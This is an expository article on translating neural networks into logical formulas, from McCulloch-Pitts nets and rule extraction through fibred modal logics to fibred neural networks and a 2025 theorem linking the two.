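# Reading neural networks as logical theories: prospects, obstacles and the role of fibring

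## What it means to read a network as a logical theory

An artificial neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and passes on a result that depends on the total. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are mostly right. The trained network works, but its weights are a long list of numbers that doesn't reveal which regularities the network depends on.

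One way to find those regularities is to translate the numbers into logic. A person can read the resulting formulas, and a program can reason with them, for example by checking for contradictions or searching for an input that leads to a forbidden output. A theory of a network is a set of formulas meant to state what the network has learned. Researchers have been writing such theories since 1943, in logics that range from plain "and", "or" and "not" to those built by fibring, a method for combining several logics in one language. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2025), in *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*, state the long-term aim as interpreting "the logical theories learnt by neural networks with the tools of computational logic".

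### Formulas, worlds and models

Propositional logic builds formulas from propositions, such as p and q, using ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not"). Each proposition is either true or false, and the semantics of the logic determines the truth value of every formula from the truth values of its propositions. For example, if p is true and q is false, then p ∧ ¬q is true and p ∧ q is false. Some logics also allow values between true and false, so a formula can be true to degree 0.7.

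Modal logic deals with several connected situations at once. Its usual semantics relies on a Kripke model, which consists of a set of possible worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are reachable from which, and a list of the propositions true at each world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* lists stages of a process, locations in space and "just abstract points in a graph" among the things a world can stand for. With the modal operators □ and ◇, the formula □A ("box A") is true at a world when A is true at every world reachable from it, and ◇A ("diamond A") is true when A is true at at least one of them.

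Suppose there are three worlds, with links only from world 1 to worlds 2 and 3. Suppose also that q is true only at worlds 2 and 3, and s is true only at world 2. Then □q is true at world 1, even though q is false there. At the same world, □s is false because s is false at world 3, but ◇s is true. World 2 has no outgoing links, so □A is true there for every A, because there is no reachable world where A is false.

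The word "model" can cause confusion because logicians and machine-learning researchers use it differently. For a logician, a model is a situation in which formulas have truth values, often one that makes a given formula true. For a machine-learning researcher, it is the trained network itself. El Harzli and colleagues add a footnote to say that they mean the logical sense, not the machine-learning one. The "model counter" that Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) run in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* also uses the logical sense, since it counts the assignments of true and false that satisfy a formula.

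### A neuron as a formula

A neuron might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1.5. It adds the weighted inputs to the bias and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The total is −1.5 when both inputs are 0, −0.5 when one is 1, and 0.5 when both are 1, so the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If p means "the first input is 1" and q means "the second input is 1", then p ∧ q describes the neuron completely. If the bias were −0.5 instead, the formula would be p ∨ q.

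*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) gives a general method for translating a network of idealised nerve cells, which either fire or do not, into logical formulas. The formula for a cell takes every set of inputs strong enough to push it over its threshold, joins the members of each set with "and", joins the sets with "or", and adds the condition that no inhibitory input is active. In a net without loops, one can then substitute the formulas into one another, cell by cell, until the formula for the output contains only the net's inputs.

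The same method works for the negative weights used in modern networks. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C − 1 is at least zero. Its formula is (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C), which is true when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true.

Three conjunctions are easy to read, but a neuron with more inputs can need hundreds. For example, a neuron with eleven inputs of weight 1 might output 1 only when at least six of them are 1. There are 462 ways to choose six inputs from eleven, and any OR of ANDs equivalent to this neuron needs a separate AND for each. The formula that El Harzli and colleagues use in their proofs would be even longer, because it lists every accepted input in full.

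| Way of writing "at least 6 of 11" | Size |
|---|---|
| List of every accepted input | 1,024 conjunctions of 11 terms |
| Shortest OR of ANDs | 462 conjunctions of 6 terms |
| Decision diagram | 36 yes-or-no questions |
| Counting expression | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁ ≥ 6 |

The decision diagram in the third row follows a construction in *BDD4BNN* (2021). It goes through the inputs one at a time, and each question in it corresponds to a count of how many inputs so far have been 1 and how many 0. Plain propositional logic therefore does not need 462 conjunctions if intermediate results can be reused. However, a reader would still have to work out that the 36 questions together compute a majority vote, which the last row states directly.

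The neuron is the same in all four rows. Whether its formula is readable depends on whether the logic has a short expression for what the neuron does. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) noticed that four separate rules their program had returned for one unit were together equivalent to "3 of {B, C, D, not(E)}".

Stating a neuron's condition compactly helps automated solvers as well as people. Yang and colleagues study binarized networks, in which every neuron outputs a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1, so each neuron is exactly an "at least k of these" condition. Translating a network of a few hundred neurons into ordinary clauses can produce millions of variables and clauses, so they built the counting condition into the solver instead. In one task, estimating how many slightly altered inputs change a network's answer, their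 method produced fully certified results for 86% of queries, compared with 4% for the clause-based baseline.

But when the weights differ, the short expression needs coefficients. *Implementations of two Algorithms for the Threshold Synthesis Problem* (Smaus, Schilling and Wenzelmann, 2023) gives 2x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2 as the compact form of a four-part OR. A neuron with eleven different weights would need eleven different coefficients, and the formula would only restate the neuron in other notation. A logic that allows arbitrary weighted sums can therefore describe any threshold network exactly without explaining anything about it.

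### From nerve nets to rule extraction

In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts described nets whose wiring was known and fixed. By the late 1980s, researchers were interested in trained nets. Early extraction methods applied roughly the 1943 approach to learned weights, searching each neuron for sets of incoming links strong enough to switch it on. The number of candidate sets doubles with every added link. Towell and Shavlik reduced the search by grouping links of similar weight, giving each link its group's average, discarding groups that made no difference, retraining the biases, and writing what was left as "if M of these N conditions hold". Their method assumed that every unit was nearly fully on or fully off. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that ignores the weights. It feeds inputs to the network,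 records the outputs and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in a classification) to imitate them. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) gives the usual names for the two approaches, "decompositional" for drawing rules from a network's parameters and "pedagogical" for drawing them from its behaviour.

### Choices that every attempt has to make

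Reading a network as a logical theory requires deciding what the propositions stand for. In the formulas of El Harzli and colleagues, each proposition corresponds to one bit of the input. McCulloch and Pitts gave every neuron its own proposition. *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (d'Avila Garcez, 2005) also treats neurons as propositions, and it treats whole networks as worlds. Its example has the same three worlds and links as the one above, with a small network for each world. Network 2 starts with s active, which activates ◇s in network 1. There, the rules "if ◇s then r" and "if r then □q" activate r and then □q, which activates q in networks 2 and 3.

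Single neurons in a large network seldom match a concept that people have a word for. A proposition can instead stand for a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons' activations that is high when some concept is present. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Fulde, 2023) reviews an experiment of this type by Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro, Gonçalves and Leite. Their networks sorted drawings of trains into types with about 99% accuracy. For each of eleven concepts, such as "war train" or "empty train", they trained a tiny one-layer network on 800 labelled images to detect the concept from the main network's activations. A rule-learning program then produced definitions like "type A means a war train or an empty train". Because people supplied the concepts, a regularity that nobody had labelled could not have its own name in the theory. Other researchers let formulas refer to whole states of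 activation rather than to particular neurons or directions.

The next step is to choose a logic, and the example of the eleven-input neuron showed how much this choice matters. Counting, modal operators and degrees of truth each make some networks easy to describe, but they usually make it harder to reason with the resulting description.

An exact translation into logic is possible for networks of on-off neurons, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a technique that turned whole networks with hundreds of inputs into Boolean circuits. For other networks the match is usually approximate, and the standard measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted formula or tree gives the same answer as the network. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which an answer is correct. Craven and Shavlik reported both for TREPAN on four tasks, with fidelity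 between 85.7% and 95.9%.

The lowest of those figures comes from a test on recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of test examples and the tree on 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. Since there were two possible answers, the tree must have been right on about 5.6% of examples where the network was wrong. The network was wrong on 9.4%, so the tree reproduced only about four in ten of its mistakes. Avoiding the network's mistakes is a merit in a classifier, but it leaves a serious gap in a description of the network, because those mistakes are what people running a safety check would most want to find.

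Finally, a logical description of a network can be uniform or non-uniform. A uniform description is one formula that matches the network on every input, whatever its size or shape, while a non-uniform description uses different formulas for different inputs. The distinction hardly matters for a network that always takes eleven bits, but it becomes important when inputs vary in size, as sentences and graphs do. Suppose a network answers "yes" when more than half the words in a sentence have some property. A non-uniform description would use "at least 2 of 3" for three words, "at least 3 of 5" for five words, and so on for every length. A uniform description would need a logic that can express "more than half". El Harzli and colleagues rank uniform results as the most powerful kind, but their own results are non-uniform.

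A non-uniform description can be of very little use. If each input can have its own formula, "true" is enough for every input the network accepts and "false" for the rest. The value of such a description depends on how many inputs share a formula and how much the formulas have in common.

### Could compute, does compute, computes in this way

People who say that a network "computes" a formula may mean three quite different things.

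They may mean that some network of the given kind could compute it. This is a claim about expressive power, the set of functions that networks of that kind can compute under some setting of the weights. McCulloch and Pitts proved, for example, that for every formula in a certain broad class, one can construct a net that behaves accordingly. Such theorems are valuable for ruling functions out, since no amount of training will help if no network of a given kind can compute the function. They don't establish whether training will find the right weights when such a network does exist.

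Reading a network as a logical theory may also mean that a particular trained network gives the same answers as a formula. Fidelity measures how closely the answers match, and a formula with high fidelity is a surrogate that one can use in place of the network to predict its outputs. We can't infer from this how the network works internally. TREPAN treats the network as a black box, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work just as well on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no neurons and answers by looking up similar past examples.

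The strongest claim, about mechanism, is that the network reaches its answer in the way the formula lays out, with something inside the network corresponding to each piece of the formula. Even perfect fidelity cannot establish this. "At least 6 of 11" can be computed by one neuron with eleven equal weights, by a network with 462 hidden neurons, one for each conjunction of six inputs, or by a chain of neurons that keeps a running count. All three agree on all 2,048 inputs. McCulloch and Pitts had already noted that indefinitely many different nets realise any given formula. They also replaced nets that change through learning with fictitious equivalents that do not, but cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

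We can tell such networks apart only by interfering with them. Switching off one hidden neuron in the network with 462 of them causes an error only on the input where exactly that neuron's six bits are 1, because any input with more 1s also activates other neurons. Many inputs go wrong if a neuron in the tallying chain is switched off. The train experiment falls somewhere between surrogate and mechanism. Its definitions agree closely with the networks' answers, and its detectors find the concepts in the activations, something TREPAN could not offer. Fulde takes this as evidence that the definitions describe the networks' actual decision processes. But a detector can pick up information that the network carries and never uses. Ruling this out would require altering the activations for "war train" and checking whether the answer changes.

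## Fibring, from combining logics to combining networks

The sentence "the guard knows that the door will stay locked" is about both knowledge and time. Each has its own modal logic, but neither logic can express the whole sentence. Expressing it takes a logic that has the operators of both and a way to evaluate formulas that nest one operator inside the other. Let K mean "the guard knows that", T mean "at every later moment", and p mean "the door is locked". Then KTp expresses the sentence above, whereas TKp means that at every later moment the guard will know that the door is locked.

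Engineers have the same need in systems with several parts. d'Avila Garcez (2004), in *On Gabbay's Fibring Methodology for Bayesian and Neural Networks*, gives the example of a robot whose visual system needs one logical representation and whose planning system needs another. Some of the robot's parts might be neural networks, and d'Avila Garcez wanted a method that could combine those too. That method, fibring, came from logic, where it was one of several ways to build a mixed language.

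### Fusion: one set of worlds, two relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combining Logics* (2007) credits the general method of fusion to Richmond Thomason, who published it in 1984. A fused Kripke model has one set of worlds, one list of the propositions true at each world, and two relations, one for K and one for T. To evaluate KTp at a world, we go to every world the guard cannot rule out, then from each of those to every later world, and check whether p is true there.

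Fusion's proof system contains the axioms and rules of both logics, which also apply to mixed formulas. For example, if Tp → p is provable, then so is K(Tp → p), by the usual rule for K. Fusion adds no axioms relating K and T.

However, unlike fibring, fusion requires every world in a model to be both a situation that the guard might be in and a moment in time.

### Fibring: jumping between models

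The logician Dov Gabbay presented fibring, a method for combining logics, in *Fibred semantics and the weaving of logics part 1* (1996). The method combines the logics' semantics ("fibring") and their proof systems ("weaving"), then allows further axioms about how the logics interact.

In a fibred model, each logic keeps its own Kripke model. Fibring functions connect the models by sending each world of one to a world of another. To evaluate a formula that starts with K at a world in the knowledge model, we follow that model's own relation. If the formula starts with T, we jump to the corresponding world in the time model and evaluate the same formula there. Propositions, "and" and "not" never require a jump.

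In Gabbay's version, the function picks both a model of the other logic and a world in it. El Harzli and colleagues use a simpler version with one fixed model per logic, and so does the following example. The knowledge model has worlds k1 and k2, which the guard cannot tell apart. The time model has two short histories, one from t1 to t2 and one from t3 to t4.

| World | Worlds reachable in its own model | Is p true? | Jumps to |
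|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | k1, k2 | yes | t1 |
| k2 | k1, k2 | yes | t3 |
| t1 | t2 | yes | k1 |
| t2 | none | yes | k1 |
| t3 | t4 | yes | k2 |
| t4 | none | no | k2 |

We can now evaluate KTp at k1:

1. K belongs to the knowledge model, so we stay there. KTp is true at k1 if Tp is true at both k1 and k2.
2. T does not belong to the knowledge model, so to evaluate Tp at k1 we jump to t1. The only later moment is t2, where p is true. Tp is therefore true at k1.
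3. To evaluate Tp at k2, we jump to t3. The only later moment is t4, where p is false. Tp is therefore false at k2.
4. Since Tp is false at one of the two worlds, KTp is false at k1.

The door will stay locked, but the guard doesn't know it. TKp, however, is true at the same world. To evaluate it, we jump from k1 to t1 and move to t2, where we need the value of Kp. K does not belong to the time model, so we jump back to k1. Kp is true there because p is true at both worlds reachable from k1.

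The table also contains a conflict, since the door is unlocked at t4 but locked at k2, the world t4 jumps to. The definition of a fibred model allows this because each model has its own list of true propositions. If we want the two lists to agree, we have to add that as a separate condition.

### What carries over from the component logics

The main reason to build a logic out of known parts is that results about the parts may still hold for the whole. For fusions of propositional modal logics, many of them do. Kontchakov, Shkatov and Wolter (2026), in *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics*, list four properties that the fusion inherits if both components have them:

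- Kripke completeness: the provable formulas are exactly those that hold throughout some class of Kripke models.
- Decidability: a program can settle, for any formula, whether it is provable.
- The finite model property: every unprovable formula fails in some finite model.
- Interpolation: if A implies B, some formula in their shared vocabulary follows from A and implies B.

These results require that the logics have separate modal operators and that no axiom mixes them. The cactus model, a construction that Kontchakov and colleagues take from Goranko and Passy, shows why. It starts with a model of one logic and attaches a fresh model of the other logic at each world, so that the two models share only that world. It then attaches fresh models of the first logic at all the new worlds, and so on without end. Each piece satisfies the axioms of its own logic, and since no axiom contains operators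 from both logics, attaching the pieces cannot make any axiom false.

Even under these conditions, some properties are not preserved. A logic is locally tabular if any finite set of propositions yields only finitely many formulas with different meanings. *Sufficient conditions for local tabularity of a polymodal logic* (2022) notes that a fusion can lack this property even when both components have it. With K and T, for example, each longer alternation (KTp, KTKp, KTKTp and so on) might express something new. A reader of a combined theory could then face infinitely many distinct statements, even though each component had only finitely many.

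Results also become weaker in richer languages. Kontchakov and colleagues study modal logics that describe objects using a single variable. Without equality, completeness and decidability still carry over. They can fail once the language has equality and names that refer to different objects in different worlds, which is equivalent to being able to express "exactly one object has property P". The proof encodes equations in whole numbers, which no general procedure can solve. The standard systems they mention remain decidable with equality, so this failure does not affect every fusion.

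All of these theorems are about fusion. For fibring by functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, joining the axioms of the components is enough for completeness in some cases, but others require extra axioms that link the logics.

### Bridge principles

The formula TKp → KTp is false at k1 in the example because TKp is true there and KTp is false. It means that if the guard will know at every later moment that the door is locked, then the guard already knows that it will stay locked. This is wrong for anyone who can still learn. A logician can add the formula as an axiom to describe guards who never learn.

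An axiom that links the operators of different logics in this way is called a bridge principle. For example, "ought implies can" links an operator for obligation to one for possibility. Another bridge principle is the axiom that whatever is logically necessary is physically necessary. In a Kripke model, this axiom means that every world reachable by the physical relation is also reachable by the logical one.

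Bridge principles sometimes appear without anyone adding them. In the product of two modal logics, each world is a pair, such as a state of the guard's knowledge and a moment in time. K changes only the first member of the pair and T only the second, so their order makes no difference and TKp → KTp is always true. Anyone who chooses the product for convenience therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the guard never learns.

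But if we add a bridge principle to a fusion, we can no longer rely on the general transfer theorems, which assume that nothing mixes the operators. We then have to prove completeness and decidability again for that particular combination.

### When a combination collapses

Two logics can also become so closely linked that the difference between them disappears. The standard example combines classical logic with intuitionistic logic, a stricter relative that does not accept p ∨ ¬p as a general law. Suppose that the combined language keeps the connectives apart, with →₁ for intuitionistic implication and →₂ for classical implication. In each logic, the deduction theorem holds: B follows from some premises together with A exactly when A → B follows from those premises alone. Gabbay pointed out that if this remains true of both arrows in the combined language, three steps are enough to merge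 them:

1. A →₁ B follows from itself.
2. By the deduction theorem for →₁, B follows from A →₁ B together with A.
3. By the deduction theorem for →₂, A →₂ B follows from A →₁ B.

The same argument works with the arrows exchanged, so the two implications are equivalent. The combination is then just two copies of classical logic.

Sernadas, Rasga and Carnielli (2002), in *Modulated Fibring and the Collapsing Problem*, trace the collapse to the usual method of pairing models of the two logics only if they use the same algebra of truth values. Intuitionistic logic allows a wider range of algebras than classical logic does, but only the classical ones suit both. Their remedy, modulated fibring, pairs models with different algebras and adds a translation between the truth values. With a suitable translation, the two implications stay distinct.

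Schechter (2011), in *Juxtaposition*, found that the collapse occurs under narrower conditions than philosophers had assumed, because it requires rules like the deduction theorem to hold for every formula of the mixed language. Schechter built a combined logic in which one set of connectives obeys all the classical theorems and entailments, the other obeys all the intuitionistic ones, and the two do not merge. Schechter also noted a drawback of modulated fibring. In the logic it produces for this case, replacing a proposition with a more complex formula can make a valid inference invalid.

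The combination of K and T avoids this collapse because it has only one set of classical connectives. *Sufficient conditions for local tabularity of a polymodal logic* cites a stronger guarantee, that a fusion of consistent logics proves nothing new in the language of either component. The collapse could return if someone described one part of a network in two-valued logic and another in a logic with degrees of truth, since implication works differently in the two logics.

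### Networks inside neurons

d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay (2004), in *Fibring Neural Networks*, carried the idea over from logics to networks. Their definition uses a neuron's input potential, which is the weighted sum that reaches the neuron before it applies its activation function. A fibring function from network A to network B takes the input potential of one neuron in A and returns weights for B. Network B is embedded in that neuron if B's output also replaces the neuron's own output.

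Running the combined network takes four steps:

1. Run A until it reaches the chosen neuron, and compute that neuron's input potential.
2. Apply the fibring function to get B's weights.
3. Run B on its own input with those weights.
4. Put B's output in place of the neuron's output, and finish running A.

An ordinary chain of networks passes numbers from one network to the next without changing their weights. In fibring, A's activity changes B's weights, and therefore the function B computes. d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay describe this as training B while A runs, although the fibring function is a fixed rule chosen in advance and no error signal guides the change.

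The fibring function makes a similar selection in logic and in networks. Gabbay's logical version takes a world and returns a model of another logic with a world in it, while the network version takes an activation and returns one of the possible settings of B's weights. El Harzli and colleagues later brought the two versions closer by having the function supply B's input as well, and they established a formal correspondence between them, which they say nobody had done before.

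The paper's simplest example computes x². Networks A and B each have one input neuron, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Every weight is 1, and every neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, so each network on its own repeats its input. We embed B in A's input neuron, hold B's input at 1, and use a fibring function that multiplies B's weights by A's input. If A's input is 3, both of B's weights become 3 and B outputs 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. A passes this on, so the combined network outputs the square of its input.

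However, the function multiplies B's current weights, so the next input starts from weights of 3. If that input is 5, the weights become 15 and the output is 225 instead of 25. d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay feed in 1/3 between the two inputs to return the weights to 1. They state that the network squares any real number exactly, but the reset fails after an input of 0, because no later multiplication can change a weight of 0. A simple fix is to calculate B's weights from their original values each time, as El Harzli and colleagues' definition does.

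The same method can compute any polynomial. To compute 5x³, d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay use an embedded network with two inputs, both held at 1, followed by two hidden neurons in a row and an output neuron. The weights from the inputs are each 5/2, and the others are 1. Multiplying every weight by x makes the first hidden neuron output 5x, the second 5x² and the output neuron 5x³. A larger network contains one such embedded network for each power of x from the second upwards and adds their outputs.

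Nesting raises the powers faster. If B squares A's value and a third network C, embedded in B, squares the result, the output is x⁴. Another level would give x⁸.

### Where the extra power comes from

D'Avila Garcez and Gabbay conclude from the polynomial result that fibred networks are more expressive than standard feedforward networks, in which signals run from input to output without loops. The conclusion is correct for the networks they have in mind, but it depends on the range of inputs and the activation function.

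Standard networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like if the inputs stay within fixed limits. van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls it a common misconception that this also holds without limits. For example, if every hidden neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, the network's output stays within a fixed bound, so it cannot follow x², which grows forever. Many modern networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. With one input, the graph of such a network's output consists of finitely many straight pieces, and x² eventually curves away from the last one.

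The multiplication in d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay's fibred networks removes this obstacle only because the multiplied values can grow without limit. Van Nuland proved that when the activation function is bounded and levels off at both ends, a larger ordinary network can approximate the product of two ordinary networks' outputs to any accuracy, over all inputs.

In practice, inputs are usually bounded, and a standard network can approximate x² between −1,000 and 1,000 as closely as an engineer wants, although it may need many neurons. When the input is a fixed number of bits, fibred networks have no advantage in what they can compute, because there are only finitely many inputs and an ordinary network of threshold neurons can compute every function of them. Most of the formulas in this field have propositions that stand for bits, so the polynomial result gives no reason to expect that fibred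 networks can represent formulas that ordinary networks cannot. Fibred networks might represent some formulas with fewer neurons or in a more readable arrangement, but d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay do not investigate this.

d'Avila Garcez makes a related claim, that nobody can flatten a fibred network into an equivalent network without embedding. This too depends on what the flat network may contain. A neuron whose activation function is z² computes x² on its own. So does a higher-order unit, which adds up weighted products of its inputs where an ordinary neuron adds up weighted inputs. With such units, the squaring network flattens into a single neuron.

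### Other networks that set weights

The idea that one network's activity can determine another's weights is older than fibred networks. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes a proposal by Christoph von der Malsburg in which a connection's effective strength is the product of a slow weight, which does not depend on context, and a fast weight, which does. This is very close to multiplying B's weights by an activation in A. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced pairs of networks in which a slow network continually reprograms the weights of a fast one. The slow network learns by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error. By contrast, d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay chose their fibring function by hand and left learning such functions to future work.

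Hypernetworks, which generate weights for other networks, use the same principle. According to *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), they can do so by producing one number for each row of an existing weight matrix and scaling the row by it. The rule in the squaring example is a cruder version that scales all the weights by the same number. *Hypencoder* (2025) instead turns a search query into all the weights and biases of a small network, adding learned base weights that capture patterns common to every query.

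Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do something similar in their attention layers. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the steps. At each position in a text, the layer uses trained matrices to compute three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It scores every position so far by multiplying the matching entries of that position's key and the current query, and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values weighted by those shares. The shares depend on the input, even though the trained matrices stay fixed.

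Without softmax, attention becomes a network that sets another network's weights. Suppose each vector is a single number and an earlier position has key 2 and value 3. If the current query is 5, the score is 2 × 5 = 10 and the output is 10 × 3 = 30. Multiplying the key and value first gives a weight of 6, and applying that weight to the query gives the same output, 6 × 5 = 30. With several earlier positions, these weights add up to a single weight, which is computed from the earlier text and applied to the current query.

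This simplified attention also multiplies activations, as fibred networks do. The query, key and value each depend on activations, so the output contains products of three activations. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) extends the idea to products over any chosen number of positions. A whole family of architectures is therefore more powerful than a standard feedforward network, and several of them learn how to set the weights, which the 2004 fibred networks did not. If fibring has a distinctive advantage, it must come from the connection with logic.

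### Which logic do fibred networks represent?

d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay hoped that nesting would let networks represent rules inside rules. Their example is (a → b) → c. Network B would encode a → b, and network A would encode X → c, where X is the neuron that contains B.

If a, b and c are simply true or false and the arrows have their classical meaning, this formula does not need nesting. It is equivalent to (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ c, which one threshold neuron can compute with weights 1, −1 and 2 for a, b and c and a bias of −0.5. The formula is harder to handle if a → b stands for a general relationship rather than the truth values of a and b at one moment. d'Avila Garcez takes an example from work by Williamson and Gabbay on Bayesian networks, which represent probabilistic dependence between events. In this example, the fact that smoking causes cancer causes the government to restrict tobacco advertising.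 The inner arrow is a fact about many people over many years. A network B that had learned this relationship would carry it in its weights, but B passes only its output for the current input back to A, and one output cannot establish that a general rule holds. d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay do not give a construction that would solve this, and they say it is an open question which logics fibred networks can represent.

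They also report no experiments. They argue that engineers could train fibred networks with backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight should change, and train the component networks separately before joining them. They add that practical use would require a comparison with standard networks.

*Computing First-Order Logic Programs by Fibring Artificial Neural Networks* (Bader, d'Avila Garcez and Hitzler, 2004) partly answers the open question. It deals with logic programs, which are sets of rules that can contain variables. One example is the rule that the number after X is even if X is not even. This rule has infinitely many instances, one for each value of X, so a network with a separate neuron for each instance could never be built.

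They solved this with a counter. Every basic statement gets a number: "0 is even" is 1, "0 is odd" is 2, "1 is even" is 3, and so on. A main network counts upwards, and each rule has its own smaller network. At each count, fibring functions change the smaller network's weights so that it tests the instance of the rule whose conclusion has the current number. When the counter reaches 5, the network for the rule above tests whether "2 is even" follows, which it does if statement 3, "1 is even", has not been accepted so far. The same few neurons can then test statement 7.

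A single number encodes the set of accepted statements. If accepted, statement 1 adds 1/3, statement 2 adds 1/9, statement 3 adds 1/27, and so on. Bader and colleagues showed that for acyclic programs, in which no statement depends on itself directly or through others, the network's output approaches the number that encodes the correct set.

The construction shows that fibred networks can, in theory, represent rules with variables. But a standard 64-bit number holds only about 33 such digits, so on an ordinary computer the encoding would lose later statements. The fibring functions also carry out part of the logic. In the general design, one of them checks whether a rule has an instance with the current number. Bader and colleagues show how simpler networks could perform this check, but only for certain kinds of rule. Above all, the construction builds a network from a known program, whereas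 reading a trained network means finding the program from the weights.

d'Avila Garcez proposed a standard for this opposite direction. Suppose we extract a logic from network A and another from network B, and then fibre the two logics. The fibring of the networks is "appropriate" if the result is the same as the logic we extract from the combined network. If networks met this standard, we could read a large network one component at a time.

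A variation on the squaring example shows that the formulas for two separate networks do not determine what their combination computes. Let −1 mean false and 1 mean true, and let p and q stand for the inputs of A and B. Separately, A outputs p and B outputs q. The combined network outputs A's input squared times B's input. Since −1 and 1 both square to 1, this output is q, whatever the value of p. Suppose we replace B with a network that has a single weight of 1 instead of two. It still outputs q by itself, but the combined network now outputs the product of the two inputs, which is true exactly when p and q have the same truth value. The separate formulas are p and q in both cases, so a logical account of fibred networks also has to describe the fibring function and what happens inside each component.

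## The theorem that matches fibred networks to fibred modal logic

El Harzli and colleagues, including d'Avila Garcez, offered such an account in a September 2025 preprint and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their main theorem is that a fibred network accepts an input exactly when a certain modal formula is true in a certain kind of Kripke model. The fibring function and the component networks appear in the Kripke model but not in the formula, so two networks that disagree on every input can have the same formula.

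### A tree of networks

In the 2004 definition, d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay embedded one network in a single neuron of another. El Harzli and colleagues allow any number of networks and arrange them in a tree. Each node holds an architecture, which specifies the number of layers, their sizes and their activation functions, but no weights. Each edge from a parent to a child is labelled with the layer at which the parent pauses and the set of positions in that layer where the child's output goes. If two children of the same parent share a layer, their positions must not overlap.

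Only the root has fixed weights. Every other network gets its weights during the run, from a fibring function on the edge from its parent. This function takes the parent's vector at the paused layer (the list of numbers the layer holds) and returns the child's weights and input. The run then proceeds as in the 2004 version, except that a child also pauses wherever it has children of its own. Each child's output overwrites the chosen positions of its parent's vector, which El Harzli and colleagues call splicing. After its last child has run, the root computes its output, and the answer is "true" if that output is above zero.

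The theorem covers trees whose root has two linear layers, a single output, and all its children at the same layer. Linear layers have no activation function, so two in a row amount to one weighted sum. The root is therefore a threshold neuron that receives a vector its children have rewritten. Any more complicated computation happens in the children and the fibring functions.

Suppose a network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂. The root's first layer copies them into a vector h = (h₁, h₂), and its second layer computes h₁ + h₂ − 1, which is above zero only if both entries are 1. One child at the first layer takes x₂ as input, and its output overwrites both entries of h. If x₁ = 1, the fibring function sets both of the child's weights to 1 and both biases to 0, so the child outputs (x₂, x₂). If x₁ = 0, the function sets both weights to −1 and both biases to 1, so the child outputs (1 − x₂, 1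 − x₂).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | What the child does | New h | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | copies x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | true |
| (1, 0) | copies x₂ | (0, 0) | −1 | false |
| (0, 1) | negates x₂ | (0, 0) | −1 | false |
| (0, 0) | negates x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | true |

The combined network computes whether x₁ equals x₂. No single threshold neuron can compute this function, so the root could not compute it without the child.

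### Kripke models made of activations

The corresponding logic has one modal operator for each layer of each network in the tree. In the example, the root has two layers and the child has one, so the language has three modal operators. Each operator has its own Kripke model, and there are jumps between the models like those between the guard's knowledge and time.

Each world in these models stands for a vector that a network might hold at the layer in question. Two worlds are related when the network, continuing from that layer, gives the same output for both. In the root's model, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are related because h₁ + h₂ − 1 is 0 for both. The vector (1, 1) gives an output of 1 and (0, 0) gives −1, so each is related only to itself.

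This relation connects vectors that produce the same network output, just as the guard's relation connected situations that the guard could not tell apart. □A is therefore true at a vector when A is true at every vector that produces the same output.

A fibred model is compatible with a network and an input x if it meets three conditions, which El Harzli and colleagues label C0 to C2:

- **C0** concerns the root. The model uses the actual root network, and in the Kripke model for the root's first layer, p₁ is true exactly when the first bit of the world's vector is 1, p₂ when the second bit is 1, and so on.
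- **C1** is the rule that two worlds are related when the network gives them the same output.
- **C2** makes the jumps follow the network's run on x. Each child has the weights that its fibring function returns during that run. From the world for x, one jump leads to the world for the child's input and another to the world for the spliced vector. The same propositions must be true at these two worlds.

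Under C2, the propositions mean different things at different levels of the tree. At the root's world for x, p₁ means that the first input bit is 1, while at the child's world it means that the first entry of the vector the child sends back to the root is 1. On the input (0, 0), both propositions are false at the root's world but true at the child's world, because the child sends back (1, 1).

Each compatible model is also specific to an input. The child's world for 0 is in the models for both (0, 0) and (1, 0), but p₁ and p₂ are true there in the model for (0, 0) and false in the model for (1, 0), where the child sends back (0, 0).

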